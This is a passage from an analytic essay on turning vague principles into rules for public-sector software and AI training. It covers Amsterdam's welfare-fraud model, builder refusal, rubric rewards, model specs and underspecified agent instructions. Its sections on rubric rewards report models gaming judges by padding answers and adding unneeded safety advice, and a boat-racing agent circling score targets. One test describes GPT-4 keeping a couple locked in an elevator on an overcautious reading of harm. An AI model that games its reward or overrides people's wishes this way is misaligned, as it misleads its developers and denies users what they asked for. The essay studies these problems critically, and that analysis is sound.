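The builder also has to sort the register, because a long one could hide the important entries among hundreds of trivial ones. Jacobs and Mulligan suggest that courts' past decisions about formulas and numerical cut-offs can show which choices need public input. Clear candidates include turning a word like "appropriate" into a fixed number and deciding whether false positives are worse than false negatives. An engineer can make trivial choices, such as the date format, without public input.

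An official with legal authority over the question and enough time to understand it must sign each of the remaining entries. Citron mentions that administrators at the Philadelphia Housing Authority met with their software provider to discuss the requirements in detail, which her source called an "uncharacteristic move for the public sector." Mulligan and Bamberger wanted central teams of government technologists to help agencies that lack expertise, and named the US Digital Service and 18F as models. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into DOGE, so agencies now have fewer places to get this kind of help.

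The contract has to give the agency enough control to make those signatures mean something. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* proposes that governments consider a vendor's openness alongside its price, and make data sharing a condition of the contract. It acknowledges drawbacks, and some vendors would presumably charge more or decline to bid. Colorado's experience suggests some further terms:

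- The agency may inspect and publish every definition, target variable and threshold.
- The vendor may not change any of them without written approval from a named official.
- The agency's lawyers write test cases with the correct answers, and the vendor runs them after every change.
- The vendor must correct a rule that contradicts the law within a fixed number of days, and pays a penalty if it does not.

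Caseworkers and applicants will still find problems that nobody put in the register. Mulligan and Bamberger recommend "contestable design," meaning software that shows people the value judgments built into it, prompts them to think at important points and lets them object. In a benefits system, the screen could show which rule caused a denial, the law behind that rule and a button for reporting a mistake. A Colorado caseworker reviewing a cancer patient's denial would then have seen an income limit with no law listed beside it, and could have reported the rule instead of typing in a false income.

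## When builders should refuse or stop

A register of choices does not help much if no official will sign it, or if the agency wants a score for a trait that nobody can define. The builder then has to decide whether to continue, and has several options besides leaving the project.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a definition | A contractor asks the state when a mental disorder is "disabling" | The agency may not answer |
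| Propose a narrower task | Predict missed court dates so that staff can send reminders | Officials may later use the score to jail people |
| Send doubtful cases to a person | Software grants the clear exemptions and a clinician reads the other files | Staff may approve whatever the screen recommends |
| Write down the interpretation and get it signed | The state's Medicaid director approves a list of codes | A signature does not make a bad proxy valid |
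| Run a pilot with a stopping rule | The agency ends the trial if errors pass a limit set beforehand | The team may ask for more time |
| Decline | A company does not bid | Someone else may build it, or a bad manual process may continue |

A pilot is useful only if somebody can recognize a wrong answer. ICE could have tested a score for "positively contributing member of society" for years without any result counting as a failure.

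### Deciding whether to build at all

Many ethics checklists ask whether a team has done everything necessary before release. Coston and colleagues object that this assumes the team will release something. They sketch a protocol that first asks whether a model is appropriate, in five parts:

1. What is the decision, and what would count as a good one?
2. Do the recorded outcomes match what the agency wants to know?
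3. Is there a plausible reason why each input would be connected to the outcome?
4. Do the people in the training data resemble the people the model will judge?
5. Are the expected benefits worth the problems found so far?

In child welfare, the second part can expose a problem that a better proxy would not fix. If an investigation leads to help for a family and the child then does well, the records make similar families look safe. Using a model trained on those records may lead an agency not to investigate the families who would benefit most. The fourth part could catch a change in the law. If a state starts requiring teachers and coaches to report suspected neglect, the hotline will get calls unlike those in the training data.

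Coston and colleagues want caseworkers and community members to help answer the protocol's questions, perhaps with an independent board reviewing the answers. But they had not yet tried the protocol with agencies, and it does not specify how bad an answer must be before a team should stop.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines machine learning that predicts people's futures in order to make decisions about them, as courts do with COMPAS. It argues that any such system is illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws. These include bad proxies, unrepresentative data, and the need for a proper appeals process, which uses up much of the money the software was supposed to save.

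Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight important systems, and found that their criticisms applied to all eight. That is a serious finding, but if every system fails a test, builders cannot use it to decide which jobs to turn down. In the journal version (2024), the researchers argue instead that these systems fail "on their own terms," meaning that they do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise, so a developer who promises less might pass. They also wrote 27 questions that builders can use to check a particular system.

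Professional codes offer some support for refusing. Under the 2018 *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), members should consider whether a job is feasible and advisable, and use their own ethical judgment to decide whether to work on it. If nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, members should keep reassessing those risks or not deploy the system. They should also report signs of danger, and may need to go outside their organization if its leaders do nothing. But a programmer usually has no license to lose, and ACM can do little more than expel violators.

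### Four reasons to decline

A builder has the best reason to decline when nobody can say what a correct answer would be. The builder can test this by having three officials separately judge the same 50 cases. They will probably agree that a person who spent most of the year in a psychiatric hospital has a disabling disorder, even if they disagree about other cases. If they disagree even on the cases that should be easy, a model has nothing to learn. Agreement is weaker evidence that correct answers exist, because all three officials may share a prejudice. The builder no longer has this reason to decline if an authority openly adopts a formula, like Canada's points for skilled workers, because the builder can then program the formula as written.

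Missing data is more often a reason to wait. Insurance claims do not show whether someone can work, but a doctor can fill in a form that does. The builder should decline if the agency will not collect the information but still wants the decision.

When deciding whether to refuse or stop, builders should consider mainly whether people can discover an error and reverse it in time. Serious errors alone are not enough reason, since judges also jail people by mistake without software. In Michigan, many people never saw the online fraud questionnaire. A builder there could have insisted on a letter and a hearing before any penalty, and refused to automate the penalty without them.

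Sometimes nobody with authority will take responsibility for the interpretation. This is the easiest problem to check for, because the builder can send the right official a one-page description of the choice and ask for a signature by a certain date. A busy official may sign after a reminder, but if nobody will sign, the builder should not make the choice alone.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI and still abandoned its model. The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for child care benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021 (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

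In Amsterdam, caseworkers check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the initial screening. The city wanted to flag fewer people and find a larger share of applications with real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

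Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy." The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Two caseworkers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether a missing bank statement justified a home visit.

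The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy," but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and the model was otherwise accurate. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Multiplying by the real-world odds of 0.07/0.93 gives about 0.096, which is a probability of 9%. Flagging people at a 9% probability makes sense if a missed error is about ten times worse than a needless investigation, whereas a 56% threshold implies that a needless investigation is slightly worse.

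The city tested its first model for bias before using it on anyone. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

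The first three measures make the model look unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and the last makes it look unfair to Dutch ones. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports notes that when groups differ in how many people deserve investigation, improving one measure will make another worse. The figures in the table imply that 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants deserved investigation. If part of that gap came from prejudiced labels, it could not be detected with the last three measures, which are calculated as if the labels were correct.

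To reduce the bias, the city retrained the model. Among people labeled worth investigating, the city gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse for everyone else. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

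In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city dropped age and some other inputs, but continued.

In 2023 the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, an employee was supposed to check each flag before a full investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which found real problems about as often as before. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

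openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to work better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot was probably too small to settle the question of bias. Suppose it had included 800 women and 800 men, and wrongly flagged 98 of the women and 80 of the men. That is a gap of about 22%, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike.

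Some of the team wanted another year or so to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

If Lighthouse Reports is right about the extra investigations, the city had a good reason to stop regardless of bias, because the model was meant to reduce investigations. But no pilot could prove that a model does not discriminate. A better stopping rule would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups and the largest acceptable number of investigations before the pilot began.

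### What refusal cost Anthropic

Amsterdam could cancel its own project without losing much, but a company that refuses a government's terms can lose more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans."

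In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Defense Department to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered it removed within 180 days. The department also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

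Both sides' terms need interpretation. Someone has to decide how much human control keeps a weapon from counting as autonomous under Anthropic's terms. Under the department's terms, its own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what is lawful.

The government's supporters, including Thayer in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), argue that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of essential technology. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Anthropic said it was worried about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

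The department had labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. Her ruling left the department free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing national-security work that the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.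 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

Most builders do not risk this much, because few supply technology the military considers essential. Anthropic was also restricting certain uses of a product the department already had, rather than refusing to build one. But its case is a warning to builders who rely on written limits, because Anthropic's limits did not protect it when the department changed its policy.

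### Objections to refusing

If a careful engineer turns down a job, a careless one may take it. The careful engineer could have chosen a better proxy or insisted on appeals, so refusing might leave the public worse off. This argument is good when care would fix the problem, but much weaker when the trait has no agreed meaning, because careful work may only make the score look more trustworthy. A replacement also may not appear. ICE hired analysts after it failed to find suitable vetting software. A builder who stays to limit the damage should decide in advance what would make them leave, because otherwise the same argument could justify any job.

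The objection that refusal can override democratic decisions is harder to answer. Suppose a legislature passes a strict bail law, voters reelect its members and the courts uphold it. An engineer who dislikes the law could justify refusing to help implement it by saying that "danger" is undefined, and nearly every law contains a word vague enough for the same argument. One engineer who quits cannot block a policy, because the agency can hire another. But only a few companies make the most capable AI models, and if they all refused the same work, they could come close to blocking it.

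How defensible a refusal is depends largely on the builder's reason for it. An engineer who sends an open question back to officials leaves the decision with them instead of quietly making it for them. An engineer who refuses because they oppose the policy should say so, and not call it a technical problem. The ACM code lets members break rules when they have a compelling ethical reason, but expects them to accept responsibility for doing so. Secretly weakening the system while pretending to comply is much harder to defend, because officials would lose control of it without knowing.

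Refusal can also leave a bad human process in place. Amsterdam had tested its caseworkers too and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision, according to Pulitzer Center. By 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

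The best response is to hold people and software to the same tests. Amsterdam could use what it learned about its caseworkers to train them or change their instructions, with or without a model. De Zwart suggested another use for an algorithm, finding people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If it made a mistake, someone might spend a few minutes reading an unnecessary letter instead of getting a visit from an investigator.

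### An order of questions for one case

Suppose a state asks a contractor to score Medicaid members for a "disabling mental disorder," using only insurance claims, and to deny exemptions to anyone with a low score. The contractor could start with the questions that are easiest to answer and most likely to end the project.

1. Who has the authority to make this decision? The state's Medicaid agency does, within federal rules, so the contractor knows where to send its questions.

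2. Can informed people agree on some of the answers? Three clinicians separately read 50 full medical files and give the same answer on 35. If they had each flipped a coin, all three would have agreed on only about 12 or 13, so there is probably something to measure.

3. Do the available data contain the answer? Only for some people. Repeated stays in a psychiatric hospital usually match a "yes" from the clinicians. A lack of claims proves nothing.

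4. Would a narrower task be enough? The software could grant exemptions when the claims are strong evidence and ask everyone else for a clinician's statement. It would never reject anyone.

5. Will someone sign the interpretation? The Medicaid director approves the list of diagnoses and hospital stays that count. If the director refused and nobody else had the authority, the contractor would stop here.

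6. What happens when the system is wrong? A mistaken exemption costs the state some money. A missed one leaves a sick person with paperwork, so the state offers help by phone and keeps their coverage going while they get the statement.

7. What result would end the pilot? The state has clinicians examine 300 randomly chosen people who did not get an exemption, and stops if more than 15 of them qualified. It also checks 300 people handled under the old process, to see whether the software is an improvement. Even if the clinicians found no mistakes among 300 people, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

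The contractor can reasonably build the narrower version. If the state insists on automatically rejecting people with few claims, the contractor should decline that part of the job, because some people will lose coverage when they were too ill to see a doctor.

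## How AI developers turn vague principles into training scores

A Medicaid contractor can ask the state to define an unclear word, while AI companies have the authority to define many of the words in their models' instructions because they write those instructions themselves, including vague ones such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm." They still have to turn the words into numbers, because much of training consists of scoring a model's answers and making high-scoring answers more likely.

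### From a principle to a reward

In a method called Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained models on a list of written principles. One principle favored the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say." He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a list like this becomes a training signal:

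1. The company writes the principles.
2. A model answers a risky request. A second copy criticizes the answer using one principle, picked at random, and the first copy revises it. The company trains a new model on the revisions.
3. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better fits another random principle.
4. The company uses these choices to reward the model in further training.

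As with "direct patient care" in Lavingia's prompt, nobody has to define "wise" at any step, and the model's interpretation can matter a great deal. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4 had to run an elevator during an epidemic under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid harming people or letting them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby, GPT-4 kept them shut in the elevator, reasoning that infection would harm them more than confinement.

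Many developers now use rubrics, which break a principle into separate criteria for each question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the criteria from a question and a sample answer, and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A judge model then marks whether each criterion is true of a new answer.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for combining the marks. Let w be a criterion's weight, positive for a wanted feature and negative for an unwanted one. Let g be 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. Then:

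Reward = (sum of w·g over wanted features + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over unwanted features) / sum of all |w|

An answer earns points for each wanted feature it has and each unwanted feature it avoids. For example, if someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure pills, the model might write a short answer and a long one, and each would earn points this way.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
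|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Names a common alternative | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | No | Yes |
| Adds irrelevant warnings | −1 | No | Yes |

The short answer scores (5 + 3 + 1)/11, or 0.82, and the long one scores (5 + 3 + 2)/11, or 0.91. If the developer changes the last weight from −1 to −4, the short answer scores 12/14, or 0.86, and the long one scores 10/14, or 0.71. Training would favor padded answers under the first weights and concise ones under the second. Whoever sets the weights decides whether irrelevant warnings are worse than a missing referral, because that can't be determined from "be helpful" alone.

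### When models exploit a rubric

Training can also expose gaps in a rubric that its writer missed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less accurate and worse overall.

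The rubric put 90.2% of its weight on things an answer should include, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy. A model can earn more of those points by saying more. It can also earn safety points by ending every answer with advice to see a doctor, even when the question doesn't call for it.

The judge may also make mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Reward hacking happens when training raises the score by appealing to the biases, such as a preference for long answers. This equation assumes that an answer has a true quality, but for a principle like "be helpful," someone has to decide what counts as quality.

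Developers can watch for this kind of exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge every 20 training steps. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The paper proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training so that the rubric keeps changing.

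A stronger judge can catch a criterion that the first judge wrongly marked as met, but it will not detect a criterion missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair the rubric before training begins, which is a better time to fix omissions such as the missing question about what counts as one speeding offense.

### Five judges and 56 principles

To measure how much the judge's reading matters, He and colleagues turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into requirements that begin "Your response must." They asked five models whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied. If p is the share of judges who said yes, the disagreement about one answer is its entropy:

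H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Disagreement was highest, at 94% of answers, for a requirement to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. One likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A strict judge would fail an answer about spreadsheets for not mentioning equality, while a lenient judge would pass it because it discriminates against nobody. The experiment may have made this worse by having judges pass or fail each answer separately. Anthropic's original principles asked which of two answers was better, and two spreadsheet answers would tie.

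He and colleagues then borrowed a remedy from courts, which interpret statutes using rules of thumb called canons. They tested 12 canons, one at a time, on the five principles that caused the most disagreement, telling all five judges to follow the same canon each time.

| Principle | Entropy with no canon | Lowest with a canon | Highest with a canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
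| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Be cautious and conservative | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most canons helped, but none was best for every principle. The negative-implication canon, under which a list excludes whatever it does not mention, worked best for equality and human control but worst for assumptions about the user. Low entropy shows only that the judges agree, and they could all agree on a reading the company never intended.

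Rewriting the principles reduced disagreement much more, although the two results are not directly comparable. In this experiment, one model judged each answer 12 times, using a different canon each time, while a second model revised the wording. For the five principles tested, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Seven people reviewed the revisions, and a majority thought the best ones kept the original meaning.

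Some of the edits still changed what the principle required. One principle required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revision required only that it "not promote or condone" them. An answer about spreadsheets clearly passes the new version but might fail the old one. The revision is probably an improvement, but it removes the duty to speak against torture and slavery, so someone at the company should approve it.

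One of the methods rewrote "minimize long-term risks for humanity" to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme." Judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but the reviewers rejected this version.

### Principles that conflict

Clear principles can still conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wanted a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud would cut costs by 50%. The model had to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice.

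The researchers collected answers from 12 models made by four companies and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each of the two values. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. All five broke the Spec in 0.7% of cases where their answers were similar, and in 9.7% of cases where their answers differed most. If five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that passes. For example, under the Spec, models had to assume that users have good intentions but also withhold dangerous information. These instructions conflict when a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal.

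The Spec's standard was sometimes too low. When a user wanted to build weapons for self-defense, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to stay protected and others only refused, but every answer passed. Training a model on this pass mark would not favor the more useful refusals.

The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The grades are also uncertain, because the three judge models read the full Spec and any two of them still agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the curriculum because everything in it was true, while another failed it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories.

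Whoever grades the answers during training has to settle conflicts between principles. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that this gives human annotators and training algorithms a great deal of discretion. A rater who always puts safety first could therefore teach a model a policy the company never wrote down.

### Measuring political neutrality

Sometimes the vague text comes from the government. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor "ideological dogmas," but it does not say how to measure truthfulness or neutrality.

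*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, made the two principles a condition of new contracts. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance suggests asking vendors for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, but sets no metric or passing score. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May on adding the requirement to its own contracts.

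OpenAI and Anthropic both published measures of political bias shortly before the December guidance. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents its measure as a test of the company's Model Spec. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's measure, published in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), to the administration's campaign against "woke AI."

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
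|---|---|---|
| Test | About 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics |
| What it scores | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Mainly whether both sides get equally good help; also counterarguments and refusals |
| Main judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
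| Result | Bias scores about 30% lower for GPT-5 models than for earlier ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

The two tests could rate the same model differently. Suppose a model warmly agrees with an angry liberal in one conversation and an angry conservative in another. It could do well on Anthropic's main measure because it helped both equally, but OpenAI's test would penalize it for amplifying their views.

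Neither test scores factual accuracy, although the order lists truth first. Two equally detailed essays full of invented statistics could count as even-handed. Anthropic's main measure also looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, so a truthful model may lose points when the evidence strongly favors one side. Anthropic separately tells Claude to be accurate, and OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate viewpoints exist," but people often disagree about where they do. A news article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that OpenAI's measure is more about preventing validation than seeking truth.

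OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, as OpenAI acknowledges, so this figure doesn't show how often political responses are biased. If one response in 1,000 were political, up to 10% of political responses could be biased.

In both tests, one of the models under test was also the main judge. Anthropic checked whether this affected the results by using other judges, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human raters in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models still seemed to apply the rubric differently. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response only noted that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude rated such pairs uneven because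 that response had not done what the user asked.

Anthropic says there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias. This lack of agreement makes it hard for an agency to enforce the order consistently. Two vendors could each submit a good score on their own test, and the agency would have to decide which test measures neutrality as the order uses the term.

### OpenAI's move toward standards

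On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also removed much of the detailed style guidance. An earlier version had advised models on when to use bullet points, for example.

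OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. In Kaplow's terms, relying on judgment in this way is a move from rules toward standards. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong when a model spends hours working on a company's software, and Hart gave the same kind of reason for requiring reasonable care.

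Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in practice, despite the new headings. The absolute prohibitions are the same, and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users is largely unchanged. The rules that OpenAI dropped mostly concerned style, where mistakes usually do little harm.

Still, users and developers lose some predictability. Anyone can check whether an answer follows a rule about bullet points, but two careful people may disagree about whether it shows "care." The judges in Zhang and colleagues' study already disagreed about roughly three in ten answers under an older Spec with more detailed rules. Mowshowitz also notes that the five values often conflict and criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers that don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

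When a court applies a standard, it usually publishes its reasons, and later courts can follow them. OpenAI decides much of what its standard means during training, through graders and rewards that users do not see. The published text is also an imperfect guide to how models behave now. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* that current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that OpenAI is exploring new ways to train them on its principles.

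OpenAI could recover some predictability by publishing more decisions on hard cases, with reasons. A good first case would be whether a model writing a homeschool curriculum may leave out evolution at a parent's request. Developers would learn more from that decision than from another sentence about honesty.

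## What an AI system should do with an underspecified instruction

No matter how OpenAI trains its models to act with "care," they will get instructions that their training did not settle. If a state official asks a coding agent to "write the program that finds medically frail members," the agent becomes the builder. The request is underspecified because either Nebraska's list of diagnoses or CMS's test of impairment would satisfy it. The agent can guess which one the official means, ask, pick one and report the choice, or decline.

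### Instructions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives people give to AI systems with contracts. In economics, a complete contract specifies what someone earns for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts almost never do this. A farmer may promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, but neither side means to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

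The AI counterpart of a contract is a reward function, which gives a value to every action in every situation. Reward functions have gaps for many of the same reasons contracts do. Designers cannot foresee everything, and adding detail takes time. Some conditions cannot be stated in a form that a court can verify or a training method can use. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat circled the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such mismatches between the reward and the intended goal are routine and largely unavoidable.

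Some gaps are left deliberately. The parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or may leave a question to a judge who will have better information. An agent can safely pick a color when someone requests a chart without specifying one. But Congress left the meaning of "undue hardship" in bankruptcy to the courts, so an agent that supplies its own definition is making a decision meant for a judge.

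Courts and custom supply terms that the parties to a contract never wrote. A cleaner knows not to read the letters on a desk, even if nobody mentioned them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can use law and culture in the same way to fill gaps in their instructions.

### A stated objective as evidence of the intended one

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer named Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She never imagines that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function does not penalize lava, and a robot that maximizes the function could drive into it. Inverse reward design avoids this by treating her function as evidence of what she wants, and that evidence is most reliable for the surroundings she had in mind.

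Let R be the reward function Alice wrote and R* the one she intended. The method assumes that she was more likely to write R if it works well by her own standards:

P(R | R*) ∝ exp(β·V)

Here V is how well the robot would do, judged by R*, if it followed R in the settings Alice designed it for. The number β is how good a designer the robot takes her to be. If β is 0, her choice reveals nothing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

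P(R* | R) ∝ P(R | R*)·P(R*)

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to Alice not minding lava and to her counting driving into it as a loss of 100. Her training ground had no lava, so R works equally well there in either case, and reading it leaves the probabilities equal. A shortcut across the lava would save 4 points of travel time but carry an expected loss of 50, so the robot should go around. In simple simulated worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this kind of inference with cautious planning, and their robots avoided the lava.

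The same reasoning could have helped with the contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Lavingia was probably thinking of doctors and medicines when he wrote "direct patient care," and may never have considered internet service. His words were good evidence of what to do with a nursing contract but weak evidence for an internet contract, which a model could have marked as doubtful.

Inverse reward design can work only if there is an intention to recover. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true objective as one that the designer "knows implicitly." Legislators who all voted for a law with the word "frail" may have had different people in mind, and perhaps nobody in government had a worked-out idea of a "positively contributing member of society."

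### Guess, ask, report or decline

Let q be the probability that the most likely reading of an instruction is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. The expected loss from guessing is then (1 − q)·L. Suppose the loss from asking is 5, because it delays the work and takes the person's attention, and the loss from declining is 20, because the work doesn't get done.

| q | L | Average cost of guessing | Cheapest choice |
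|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 50 | 2.5 | Guess |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 | Ask, or decline if nobody can answer |

Suppose asking has a loss of 5, a wrong guess has a loss of L, and the agent's guess is right with probability q. Guessing has a lower expected loss than asking when q is greater than 1 − 5/L. This threshold is 0.9 when L is 50 and 0.995 when L is 1,000, so an agent that is 95% sure should go ahead with a draft chart but ask before deleting records.

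The table assumes that asking gets a useful answer. If it does so only half the time, the expected loss from asking in the first row is 5 plus half of 10, or 10, which is no better than guessing. In the last row, it is 5 plus half of 20, or 15, which is still better than declining immediately.

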